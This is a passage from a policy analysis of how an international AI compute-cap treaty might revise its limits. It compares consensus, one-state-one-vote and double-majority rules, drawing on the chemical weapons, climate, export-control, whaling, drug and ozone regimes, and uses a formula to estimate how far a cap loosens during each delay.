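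Russia then held talks with the three Western sponsors and submitted a modified text on 24 September, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). On 27 November the Conference adopted both proposals with one fall of the gavel. No delegation asked to speak, and applause followed, according to CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). The OPCW notified members on 10 December, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the date given in its *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

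The change took 600 days from the first proposal to entry into force. If nobody had objected, it would have taken 360: 90 for the Council, 90 for the objection period and 180 before the change took effect. The objections added 240 days, nearly all of them spent waiting for the Conference's annual session. Counting from the finding, the change took 787 days, or about 26 months. The formula g^(D/12) converts these delays into the following loosening factors for a compute cap.

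| Delay | Days | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to entry into force, no objection | 360 | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Proposal to entry into force, as it happened | 600 | 6 | 19 | about 140 |
| Finding to entry into force, as it happened | 787 | 11 | 48 | about 640 |

Chemical lists do not loosen like this, and the members lost less by waiting than the table implies, because the treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, listed or not. Listing mainly determines what states must declare and open to inspection. A compute cap itself sets what is prohibited, and each cut would stop American and Chinese companies from doing something they want to do, so resistance would probably be stronger than it was in 2019.

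Russia could delay the listing, but it probably could not have stopped it, since two thirds of the voting members could have adopted it at the Conference. That gave Russia a reason to settle. Other states also accepted Russia's own additions, and the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* links this to the change in Russia's position.

The timetable could be much shorter. With 30 days for evaluation, 30 for objections and 30 before entry into force, an uncontested cut would bind in 90 days. At a g of 6, the cap would loosen by about 55 per cent in that time. A contested cut would still depend on the treaty's rules for what follows an objection.

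### The climate convention's missing rule

The 1992 climate convention sets no voting rule for most decisions. It required the parties to adopt rules of procedure by consensus at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995. Draft rule 42 allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, a standard clause in UN bodies. Depledge recounts how Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters insisted on consensus for all substantive decisions, advised by American lobbyists linked to the fossil fuel industry, who passed notes to delegates during meetings. Rich countries also wanted consensus on financial decisions, where developing countries preferred a vote. The parties have applied the draft rules ever since, except for rule 42, and they decide by consensus because they never agreed on a voting rule.

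Amendments to the convention are an exception. Three quarters of the parties can adopt one, although it still needs national ratification. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment to add a voting rule, but never won enough support.

A compute treaty that left its voting rule to a later meeting would run the same risk, because any member that expected to gain from deadlock could then refuse every rule except consensus. Miotti's draft specifies no majority, so it leaves the voting rule open.

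A well-known example of a weakened decision is the agreement reached at the 2021 Glasgow climate conference. The draft called for a "phaseout" of coal. After objections, mainly from China, India and South Africa, delegates changed this to "phase down" in the final meeting, despite protests from Switzerland and others. Governments that wanted the stronger text accepted the weaker one because they would otherwise have lost the agreement.

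Postponement also remains common. Power Shift Africa's *What is Rule 16 of the UNFCCC?* explains that when the parties could not agree a text on adaptation to climate change in mid-2026, negotiations moved to the November conference in Antalya under a rule that carries unfinished items forward. At a g of 6, a five-month delay would roughly double what a compute cap permits.

Depledge acknowledges that the parties adopted the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under consensus, but she also counts many decisions that they abandoned, diluted or postponed because a handful of states objected.

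### The export-control deadlock

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers technology closer to AI, including some advanced chips and the machines that make them. Its 42 member states agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian items with military uses) and change those lists by consensus. Each member then controls exports of the listed items under its own law. The members include Russia and the United States but not China.

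Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used that rule to block new controls on emerging technologies, according to the law firm Covington's *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) attributes the small number of list changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The members still agreed on some changes in December 2025, when they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, among other things, and dropped controls on certain temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

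Other members have responded by bypassing Russia. Seven EU countries, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, adopted national lists that may differ from one another, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. In May 2025 all EU member states accepted additional controls that the Wassenaar list did not yet contain, and in September the Commission added them to the EU's common list. It did the same in 2026. New entries include chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The software company AEB's *Check your material master* gives 20 November 2026 as the date they took effect.

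In late 2026 the Wassenaar Arrangement still works for minor updates, but its members make the most important additions elsewhere. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that Washington and its allies have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. Russia was still listed as a member at the end of 2025. The members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026.

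Even uncontested updates are slow to become binding. The November 2026 regulation also wrote the arrangement's December 2025 decisions into EU law, nearly a year after the members agreed on them. If g is 6, a compute cap would loosen more than fivefold in that time.

Bypassing the objector works for export controls because states that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools don't need Russia's consent to refuse to sell them. It would not work for a compute cap if the objector were the United States or China. The other members could lower their own caps, but the state whose training runs worried them most would keep the old one.

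### A compute cap under consensus

Consensus makes joining safe because, as with a veto, no member can be outvoted. It also reduces the gain from membership, because every other member can block revisions too.

Consensus could block or delay more cuts to the compute limit as membership grows, because any member can veto a cut. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a particular cut, independently of the others. The cut then passes with probability 0.98^n, where n is the number of members. That is 96 per cent if the United States and China are the only members, 43 per cent with Wassenaar's 42 members, and 2 per cent with 193 members. At 43 per cent, a body that meets once a year would take an average of sixteen extra months to pass the cut, if the odds were the same at each meeting.

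The last figure is clearly too pessimistic, since the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention changed their list about thirteen months after the first proposal. Governments do not object at random. A small state seldom stands alone against a text that the large powers support, and when Bolivia did so in 2010, the chair overruled it. Reaching consensus probably depends in practice on how many members have both a strong interest in the outcome and the power to withstand pressure. For a compute cap, those members certainly include the United States and China, and perhaps a few others with large data centres.

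Outcomes also drift towards what the least willing member will accept. If a cap left unrevised becomes six times looser each year, and one member will never accept more than a halving, then after three years the cap is 27 times too loose, even though the members agreed to a cut every year.

A government can also hold out on a cut it would be willing to accept. China might agree only if the United States relaxed its restrictions on chip exports, or another member might ask for money or posts in the technical body. The concession Russia won in 2019 did no harm, because it added chemicals to the list. A concession on a compute cap could easily be an exemption for some national project, which would weaken the limit.

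Bargaining under consensus favors the government that minds delay least, which here is the one that wants a looser cap. Only a shared fear of what the next models might do would remove that advantage.

Consensus cannot keep a government in a treaty it no longer values. Under the Paris Agreement, the United States could block any decision and set its own emissions target, but it still left in 2020 and, after rejoining in 2021, left again in January 2026.

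### Whether governments obey consensus decisions better

Defenders of consensus reply that a slow decision is worth the wait if governments then carry it out. Maggi and Morelli's model gives a reason to expect that they will, since no government has to implement a decision it opposed.

The OPCW's record offers some support. In June 2018, a special session voted, over the opposition of several members, to let the organisation's staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. That vote led to repeated fights over money. The members then failed to reach consensus on the 2019 budget, which included money for this work, as CWC Coalition reports. A year later, Russia and China attacked the next budget, and the United States called for a roll-call vote. On the same day, the Conference adopted the Novichok listing by consensus in seconds, and that decision did not lead to similar fights.

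But the voted decision took effect anyway. The members approved the funding by majority, and in April 2020 the new investigation team published its first findings, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. The two decisions also had different stakes, since naming Syria's forces hurt an ally of Russia, whereas listing a few more nerve agents required very little from anyone. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Consensus tends to produce decisions of that kind, so a good compliance record under it is weak evidence of how members would respond to a deep cut in a compute cap.

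Evidence from the climate talks supports a narrower claim, that a powerful state can disrupt an organisation that overrides it. After the chair ignored Russia in Doha, Russia demanded a review of how the parties take decisions, and the resulting dispute blocked the work of one of the convention's two permanent subsidiary bodies for a whole session in 2013. This does not show that a state will disobey a decision it opposed.

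The Novichok listing is the most awkward case for defenders of consensus. On 20 August 2020, ten weeks after the listing took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny collapsed on a flight from Siberia, and German military scientists later identified a Novichok agent. The OPCW reported in October that the substance resembled two of the newly listed groups but was not on the list. Germany, Britain and other Western governments held the Russian state responsible, which Russia denied. If those governments were right, Russia violated the treaty's general ban on chemical weapons within a year of joining the consensus to tighten its list. A government could likewise consent to a lower compute cap and then hide a training run, so compliance would probably depend more on what inspectors could see than on whether members adopted the cap by consensus or by vote.

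## Qualified majority with one vote per state

Under a qualified majority, a decision passes once a fixed share of the members, usually two thirds or three quarters, votes for it. A government that opposes a lower cap therefore needs allies to block it, whereas under consensus it could do so alone. Most treaty bodies that vote this way give each state one vote, whatever its size or stake.

### Counting the votes

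The blocking minority is the smallest number of opponents that can stop a decision. If a body counts N votes and a decision needs K of them, the blocking minority is N − K + 1. In a body of 60 states, a two-thirds majority requires 40 votes, so 21 opponents can block a decision. A three-quarters majority requires 45 votes, so 16 opponents are enough.

These figures assume that the body counts all its members. Many treaties count only members "present and voting", which leaves out absent delegations and those that abstain. If 18 of the 60 states stayed away or abstained, only 42 would count.

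| States counted | Two thirds | Opponents needed to block | Three quarters | Opponents needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 members | 40 | 21 | 45 | 16 |
| The 42 that vote | 28 | 15 | 32 | 11 |

If the rule counts all members, not voting has the same effect as voting no. When 18 of 60 states don't vote, three no votes defeat a two-thirds proposal, because only 39 states are left to support it. If the rule counts only votes cast, it takes 15 no votes to defeat the proposal.

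Britain lost a vote this way in the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whale hunting. It had proposed a resolution calling on Japan to stop catching whales for research. Sixteen states supported it, four opposed it and four abstained, according to Hansard (1989), the record of the British Parliament. The resolution failed because it needed 17 votes, a majority of the 32 members eligible to vote.

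Counting only the votes cast would make a compute cap easier to revise, since many governments would have no firm view on how many operations it should allow. It would also make it easier to outvote the few that did.

A government that loses a vote can comply, use an opt-out if the treaty has one, or leave. Governments that lost votes on whaling have done all three.

### The whaling moratorium

Article III of the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) gives each member of the International Whaling Commission one vote. Catch limits are in an annex called the Schedule, which three quarters of the members voting can change without national ratification.

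In 1972, a UN conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but supporters did not have the votes until 23 July 1982, when a ban passed by 25 votes to 7 with 5 abstentions, according to a U.S. Congress (1982) hearing. It needed 24 of the 32 votes cast. If the rule had counted abstentions, it would have needed 28 and failed. Most of the states that voted for the ban had no whaling industry. Eight members still had one, and all of them except Spain voted against, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*.

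The 1946 whaling convention protects outvoted governments by letting them opt out of changes to its Schedule. A change takes effect 90 days after the Commission notifies members of it, unless a government objects. An objection postpones the change by another 90 days, during which other governments can object too. The change then binds every member except the objectors, which stay exempt until they withdraw their objections.

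Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the ban. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted no but did not object, so the ban bound them. It entered into force for the states that did not object on 3 February 1983, according to the footnotes in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018). It set their commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season.

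Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. In return, the Commission let it keep its existing quota for one species for another year, according to a contemporary press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Japan withdrew its objections in stages in 1987 and 1988 because of pressure from Washington. Under American law, a country that undermined the Commission could lose its right to fish in American waters, which was worth far more to Japan than whaling. A compute body could not count on similar pressure, since no third country has that much leverage over the United States or China.

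Norway kept its objection. In June 1992 its prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, announced that hunting would resume the next year, despite American and British protests (Los Angeles Times, *Norway, Iceland to Hunt Whales Again*, 1992). Norway set a quota of 296 minke whales for 1993 (EBSCO, *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*). The United States considered trade sanctions but never imposed them. Norway now kills more than 500 minke whales a year, according to EIA, a group that campaigns against whaling, and this breaks no treaty obligation.

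Iceland left the International Whaling Commission in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the ban on commercial whaling. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

Japan kept whaling under a clause that lets each government issue its own permits for scientific research. It also tried to bring back commercial whaling by vote. The 1982 decision had promised a review by 1990 that could lead to new catch limits, but ending the ban also takes three quarters of the votes. *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* (Herro) reports that in 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary". Lifting it would have taken 49 of those 65 votes. In September 2018 members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to reopen some commercial whaling. Japan gave notice that December and left on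 30 June 2019. It has since hunted commercially in its own waters and stopped its Antarctic hunts.

An American or Chinese negotiator would notice that the whaling moratorium, adopted as a pause, has lasted four decades because a little over a quarter of the votes is enough to keep it. The electorate also changed. In 1982, 37 members voted or abstained. By 2006 more than 65 did, many of them states that had never hunted whales. Opponents of whaling accused Japan of buying support with development aid, which Japan denied. When each state has one vote and most states have little at stake, votes are cheap to recruit.

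The ban still ended most commercial whaling, so its supporters got much of what they wanted even though the most determined whalers never stopped. According to Statista, 1,213 whales were reported killed in 2023. Aboriginal hunters, whom the ban does not cover, took 369 of them, and countries outside the Commission took 294. Members killed the other 550 under objections or reservations or in breach of the rules. Japan, Norway and Iceland have killed more than 44,000 whales since 1986 (EIA, 2024).

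### Voting on drugs

The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs does a job closer to that of a compute body, because it regularly updates technical lists on expert advice. The World Health Organization (WHO) reviews a substance and recommends whether to control it, and then the Commission's 53 member states vote. They decide for more than 180 parties to the drug treaties, most of which have no vote in a given year.

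The required majority depends on the treaty. Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961, which covers drugs such as heroin and cannabis, a simple majority of members present and voting is enough. Article 17 of the United Nations' *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, which covers drugs such as LSD and many sedatives, requires two thirds of all members, or 36 votes. Eighteen states can therefore block a listing by voting no, abstaining or being absent. Thirteen EU countries had votes in March 2025, when a European Union document proposed that they take a common position. If all thirteen opposed a listing under the 1971 convention, they would need five more states to block it.

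A government that votes against a decision is bound like any other. Under the 1961 convention (United Nations, 2013), a decision takes effect for each party on the day that party receives notice. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the decision, but must apply it in the meantime. The 1971 convention gives parties 180 days before a decision takes full effect, and within that time a government can claim "exceptional circumstances" and exempt itself from some controls on a newly listed drug. It must still license manufacturers and traders, restrict imports and exports, and punish violations.

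The Commission's most contested recent vote was on cannabis. WHO had recommended removing it from Schedule IV, the 1961 convention's list of especially dangerous drugs, while keeping it under the ordinary controls of Schedule I. The proposal passed on 2 December 2020 by 27 votes to 25, with Ukraine abstaining. The United States voted in favour, and China and Russia voted against (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, 2021). Under the 1971 rule, the proposal would have fallen nine votes short. The Commission also rejected four other WHO proposals on cannabis that day, one of them by 43 votes to 6, so members may reject a technical body's advice even when a simple majority is enough to adopt it.

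China and Russia lost very little from the vote, because the 1961 convention lets governments keep stricter controls than it requires. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how a great power would react if a majority ordered it to give something up.

The cannabis decision was also slow. WHO began its review on 2 December 2016, exactly four years before the vote (Riboulet-Zemouli and Krawitz, *WHO's first scientific review of medicinal Cannabis*, 2022). In March 2020 the members postponed the vote until December to study the consequences (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, *2020 CND Decision 63-14*, 2020). At a g of 6, a compute cap would loosen about 1,300-fold in four years.

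Uncontested listings go faster. In March 2025 the Commission added four synthetic opioids called nitazenes to the 1961 lists with no votes against. It added two other drugs, HHC and carisoprodol, under the 1971 convention. CND Blog's *Plenary — Wednesday morning session* (2025), notes by civil-society observers, records that Brazil asked for more time on carisoprodol, which it did not control at home. The chair went ahead with the vote, and the listing passed 48 to 0, with Brazil and the United States abstaining.

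The UN notified governments on 9 June, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2025). The nitazene decisions took effect when governments received the notice, and the other two took effect on 6 December. The table applies the loosening formula to these intervals and to the whaling vote.

| Decision | Date of vote | Days until it took effect | How far a cap would loosen at g = 6 | What an outvoted state could do |
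|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling moratorium | 23 July 1982 | 195 | 2.6 times | Object and stay exempt |
| Nitazenes (1961 convention) | 12 March 2025 | 89 | 1.5 times | Ask for a review |
| HHC and carisoprodol (1971 convention) | 12 March 2025 | 269 | 3.7 times | Claim a partial exemption |

The process still lags behind the chemists who make new drugs. By 2025 UNODC had recorded 30 nitazenes, ten of which governments had placed under international control since 2021. In March 2026 the Commission listed two more nitazenes and a synthetic cannabinoid. One nitazene passed by 48 votes to none, with Qatar abstaining, and the other two substances each passed by 49 to none. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, China's delegate said that his country already controlled both families as classes. Members can also vote only on changes that someone proposes. WHO reviewed the coca leaf and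 recommended keeping it in Schedule I, so, as WHO explained, the 2026 session held no vote on it. If only the technical body in a compute treaty could propose a cut, its failure to propose one would have the same effect as a lost vote.

Members have recently begun voting on non-binding political resolutions too. They adopted these by consensus for decades, but in 2025 the United States forced votes on all six and lost every time. One of the six set up an independent panel to review the drug control system. It passed by 30 votes to 3 (Argentina, Russia and the United States), with 18 abstentions, according to *Vienna After Consensus* (2025), a report by IDPC, a network of groups that want drug policy reform.

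In 2026 members again voted on every resolution, and China and India also called for votes. Sponsors of one text closed negotiations on the second day of the session and put it to a vote with several paragraphs still in dispute. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026) argues that this could shift power from the countries that block texts to the countries that write them. If the same happened in a compute body, each proposed cut to the limits would be diluted less.

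The United States did not walk out. It got its own resolution on protecting supply chains adopted in 2026, according to the White House's *The United States Advances America-First Drug Control Agenda* (2026). But the only votes it had lost were on texts it could ignore, and it already controlled the drugs on which it abstained.

When a drug treaty does restrict something a state cares about, the state may leave and seek an exemption, as Bolivia did. Bolivians have chewed coca leaf for centuries, and the 1961 convention required governments to end the practice. Bolivia left the convention at the start of 2012 and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation for coca chewing. A third of the parties could have blocked its return, but only 15 objected.

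### Majority voting in the European Union

The European Union uses majority voting more than any other group of states, but its rule only partly treats states equally. The Council, where national ministers vote on EU laws, normally needs the support of 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27), together holding at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote. A blocking minority must contain at least four states. Without that condition, Germany, France and Italy could together block any law, because they have about 47 per cent of the EU's population.

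Outvoted governments usually comply because EU law is enforceable, which has little to do with these percentages. National courts apply EU law even when national law conflicts with it. The European Commission can sue a government in the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine that government. In June 2024 the court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for defying an earlier judgment on asylum. When Hungary did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from the country's EU funds.

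Members also vote on hundreds of subjects, so a government that loses on fishing may win on farm subsidies. All of them gain from selling freely in one another's markets, and a member that leaves loses much of that access. Britain left in 2020, more than three years after its voters chose to go, and its official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, assumes that leaving will make the country about 4 per cent less productive in the long run.

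Majority voting has failed when a government cared enough about the outcome. In 1965 France boycotted the Council of the European Economic Community for about six months, partly to stop a planned extension of majority voting. The other members then accepted in practice that they would not outvote a government on a very important national interest, and for most of the next twenty years they rarely outvoted anyone. In September 2015 EU ministers outvoted Hungary, Slovakia, Romania and the Czech Republic on sharing out 120,000 asylum seekers. Hungary took none of them, and the Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020, after the scheme had expired.

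EU members still require unanimity for most decisions on foreign and security policy. The United States and China would probably see a limit on their most advanced AI as a security matter, and they share no court, market or budget that could be used to enforce a majority decision.

### Cutting a compute cap by majority

A compute treaty could combine the fastest parts of these examples. Members might meet within weeks of a proposal, vote by a two-thirds majority of those present, and be bound by the new cap as soon as they receive notice. An uncontested cut could then take effect in a month or two, before the cap had loosened much even at a g of 20.

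The leading AI states would have almost no control over the result. If all 193 members of a treaty voted, 129 votes would pass a cut and 65 would block it. Suppose the United States voted no, along with the 34 countries that joined its pro-growth statement in 2026 and the 29, including China, that signed the agreement for China's new AI organization. If no country belonged to both groups, the opponents would have 64 votes, one too few to block the cut.

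That makes it hard for either government to keep its chance of being outvoted low, and in the earlier example that chance decided whether joining was worthwhile. A smaller body has the same problem if votes stay equal. Under MIRI's 2025 draft, a council of 15 states would decide by simple majority, so eight members could outvote both leading AI states.

Treaty drafters might offer an opt-out to make joining safer, as the whaling convention does. Suppose that under the whaling rules, members vote to cut the cap from 10^24 FLOP to 1.7 × 10^23. The United States objects on day 80, which delays the new cap until at least day 180 and gives China extra time to object as well. China would have good reason to, since complying would restrain its own companies while American ones carried on. The cut would then probably bind only states that were not going to train models above the new cap anyway.

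If the two governments objected to one cut, they would still be bound by the old cap. But if they objected to every cut, then after two years at a g of 6 their companies could train models that would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP when the treaty began, 36 times the original limit.

Norway's exemption is tolerable because the harm from whaling is proportional to the number of whales killed. Norway takes a few hundred animals a year from a population that scientists put above 100,000, and other countries' restraint still saves whales. But if supporters of a compute cap are right about the danger, one model trained above the safe level could cause the disaster the treaty is meant to prevent, even if every other state held back. Norway also had a small share of world whaling, while the likely objectors to a compute cut hold most of the world's AI computing power.

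A partial exemption, like the one in the 1971 drug convention, would do less damage than a full one. The objecting state's training run would still go ahead, but the state would stay open to inspection and keep reporting its runs, so other governments would at least know what it was building.

If the treaty had no opt-out, an outvoted power could still leave, and Japan's withdrawal from the International Whaling Commission suggests that it might do so after years of losing votes. An AI power would have much less reason to wait. Japan gave up little by staying because it kept catching whales under its own research permits. But a government bound by an effective compute cap would fall behind any rival outside the treaty from the first month.

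### The claim to an equal vote

One argument for equal votes is that every country bears the risk. If an AI system escaped human control or helped someone release a dangerous virus, people in Kenya and Peru would suffer along with Americans and Chinese, even though the Kenyan and Peruvian governments had no part in building it and their companies earned little from it. On this view, giving the leading AI states special voting power would let the countries that create the risk decide how much of it others must bear. The American and Chinese governments might also agree too easily on a loose cap, since each could prefer that to losing its lead over everyone else.

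The argument strongly supports giving exposed states a real say, but it fits one vote per state badly. The risk falls on people, and India would have the same vote as Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 inhabitants. Counting population, as the EU does, would fix that, but it would make the rule even harder for Washington to accept, because the United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and China about 17 per cent.

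States without frontier developers might not vote for safety either. Many want more access to AI, and some might support a looser cap in exchange for chips, data centres or aid. The whaling commission's history suggests that both sides would seek such votes.

The larger problem is that an equal vote protects nobody if the United States and China are not bound by the result. Exposed states could use a blocking minority to stop members from raising the cap, but not to stop it from becoming looser in effect when nobody acts. To prevent that, they need the United States and China to accept a lower cap.

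## The Montreal Protocol's double majority

Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can bind the governments it outvotes, but only if it includes most of the developing countries that vote and most of the industrial ones. The treaty limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, many people regard it as "the most effective environmental treaty in history". Its members have repeatedly tightened numerical limits on expert advice without sending each change to national parliaments, and a compute body would need to do the same.

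### How a new limit becomes binding

Article 2, paragraph 9 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out the procedure for an adjustment, which is a change to the limits on a chemical the treaty already controls.

The parties must base any adjustment on an expert assessment. They review the limits at least every four years, with advice from panels on science, environmental effects, technology and economics. More than 500 scientists and other experts contributed to the assessment behind the 1990 changes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). A compute body could not wait four years between assessments, so it would need permanent staff who could report at any time.

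The treaty's secretariat must then send the proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Legal Drafting Group* (1989) calculated that for a meeting in June 1990 the last day for proposals was 1 December 1989. The group added that the parties could still consider a later proposal if it was closely enough related to one already circulated. Under a compute treaty, the same flexibility would let the technical body circulate, before every meeting, a routine proposal to lower the cap and then update the number when better estimates of algorithmic efficiency arrived.

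At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only once they have exhausted those efforts. The Protocol sets no deadline for reaching consensus and does not say who decides when efforts are exhausted, so a government that wants delay can keep asking for more talks. A compute treaty could avoid this problem by allowing a vote after a fixed number of days.

An adjustment needs the support of two thirds of the parties voting, a majority of the developing countries voting, and a majority of the other parties voting. Abstentions and absences don't count. The Protocol places a country in the developing group if it has developing-country status and used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original CFCs and halons per person per year.

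The UN Secretary-General then notifies the parties, and the adjustment takes effect six months later unless the decision sets a different date. The Protocol permits no reservations, so an adjustment binds even a state that "actually votes against" it, as Gallagher (1992) points out in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*. A government that objects can withdraw, but withdrawal takes a year, longer than an adjustment normally takes to become binding. Miotti's draft compute treaty would let states withdraw on six months' notice, making it easier to escape a new limit.

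### From twelve months to twenty-four

Suppose the parties meet once a year. If the experts report just before the deadline for proposals, six months pass before the meeting and six more before the adjustment binds, so the delay is twelve months. If they report just after the deadline, the parties can't act on the finding until the next year's meeting, eighteen months away, and the delay is twenty-four months.

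The parties can shorten the longer wait by calling an extraordinary meeting. UNEP's *Draft rules of procedure for meetings of the parties* (1989) provide for one within 90 days of a request supported by a third of the parties. The six months' notice would still apply, so the total could not fall much below a year unless the decision set an earlier effective date. Even if an adjustment took effect on the day of the vote, a compute cap would loosen by a factor of about 2.4 during the notice period at a g of 6.

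The 1990 changes fell between these two cases. The expert panels presented their findings at a meeting that opened in Nairobi on 28 August 1989, according to UNEP's *Final Report* (1989). The parties adopted the adjustments in London on 29 June 1990. The adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to a treaty compendium from the US Marine Mammal Commission, 556 days (a little over eighteen months) after the Nairobi meeting opened.

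| Case | Delay in months | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding just before the notice deadline | 12 | 3 | 6 | 20 |
| The 1990 adjustments | 18 | 5 | 15 | 96 |
| Finding just after the notice deadline | 24 | 9 | 36 | 400 |

Even the best case assumes that the UN sends out the notification at once, as the Protocol requires. The UN has usually been slower. The London adjustments took 251 days to enter into force after the vote, instead of about 180. The next set, adopted in Copenhagen on 25 November 1992, took 301 days, going by the date in a 1993 United Nations handbook. The adjustments of September 1997 took 261 days, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment by the Ninth Meeting of the Parties* (1997). Subtracting six months from these periods suggests that notification took between ten and seventeen weeks. At a g of 6, a ten-week wait loosens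 a compute cap by about 40 per cent. A treaty could avoid this wait by having decisions take effect a fixed number of days after the vote.

The double majority causes none of this delay, so drafters could keep the three tests and change only the calendar. With a meeting every two months, thirty days' notice and thirty days before a new cap binds, an adjustment would take between two and four months. At a g of 6, the cap would loosen by 35 to 82 per cent in that time, compared with a factor of 6 to 36 on the Protocol's calendar.

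### Why developing countries wanted a new rule

The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority of the parties voting, representing at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Undoing the planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs required two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption.

Industrial countries used most of the ozone-depleting chemicals. At the Nairobi meeting, UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, described the developing countries' contribution to the problem as negligible. A consumption test therefore gave developing countries almost no weight, and they could rely only on their number of votes. A few industrial powers that together used more than half the chemicals could block any change.

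Developing countries were still a minority when the parties met in London in 1990. They made up about 24 of the 54 parties present, going by the attendance list in UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Under a plain two-thirds rule, the industrial states could have passed a decision with the votes of about seven developing countries. China and India had not yet joined.

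Several developing countries therefore asked for protection. They first proposed, in Nairobi, that any developing country could veto a decision affecting developing countries by voting against it. By March 1990 negotiators were considering two other options, both printed in UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*. One kept the consumption test and added a requirement for a two-thirds majority of the developing countries voting. The other dropped the consumption test without replacing it.

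The compromise, UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, deleted the consumption test and required a majority in each group. Developing countries settled for a majority of their group instead of two thirds or all of it. Industrial countries lost the weight their consumption had given them, but could still block decisions if most of them agreed. A compute treaty with the 1987 rule would have a form of weighted voting, based on compute instead of consumption.

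Gallagher sees the new rule as a sign of the parties' greater concern for developing countries that used little of the chemicals. As part of the same bargain, the amendment also created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, promised them new technology on fair terms, and confirmed their right to comply ten years later than everyone else. After the parties adopted the package, India's delegate said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and the Chinese delegate said they would recommend that their countries join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

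It is hard to say how much the voting rule influenced governments' decisions to join. Those that joined also received money, technology and extra time to comply, and the parties had set the fund at $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China, India and others joined. The voting rule probably mattered as a guarantee that later meetings could not take these benefits away over those governments' objections.

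The United States accepted the rule too, although binding amendments were one reason President Reagan had rejected the seabed treaty. In 1987 his government signed the Montreal Protocol, which let two thirds of the parties tighten its limits, and in 1988 the Senate approved it with no votes against. Gallagher notes that the clause did not seem to attract the negotiators' attention. The consumption test gave the United States a good deal of protection at first, but the country later ratified the London Amendment, which removed that test.

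The double majority is the best precedent for an American government that wanted to accept majority decisions on a compute cap, but it has legal limits. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a later decision by the parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide. The judges thought that treating such decisions as American law would raise constitutional doubts about giving lawmaking power to an international body. The parties' decision was not an adjustment, however, and Congress had already told the US Environmental Protection Agency to speed up domestic cuts when the Protocol's cuts were sped up. An American law on compute would probably need a similar instruction.

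### Seven adjustments and no known vote

The parties have adopted adjustments at seven meetings, according to the list in UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*.

| Year | Place | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | London | End CFCs and halons by 2000, instead of halving CFCs and freezing halons |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | Bring the end forward to 1996 for CFCs and 1994 for halons |
| 1995 | Vienna | End methyl bromide by 2010 in industrial countries |
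| 1997 | Montreal | Bring that date forward to 2005, and set 2015 for developing countries |
| 1999 | Beijing | Phase out the remaining CFC production for developing countries' basic needs |
| 2007 | Montreal | End HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs, ten years earlier |
| 2018 | Quito | Allow a few small uses of HCFCs to continue, such as servicing fire-protection equipment |

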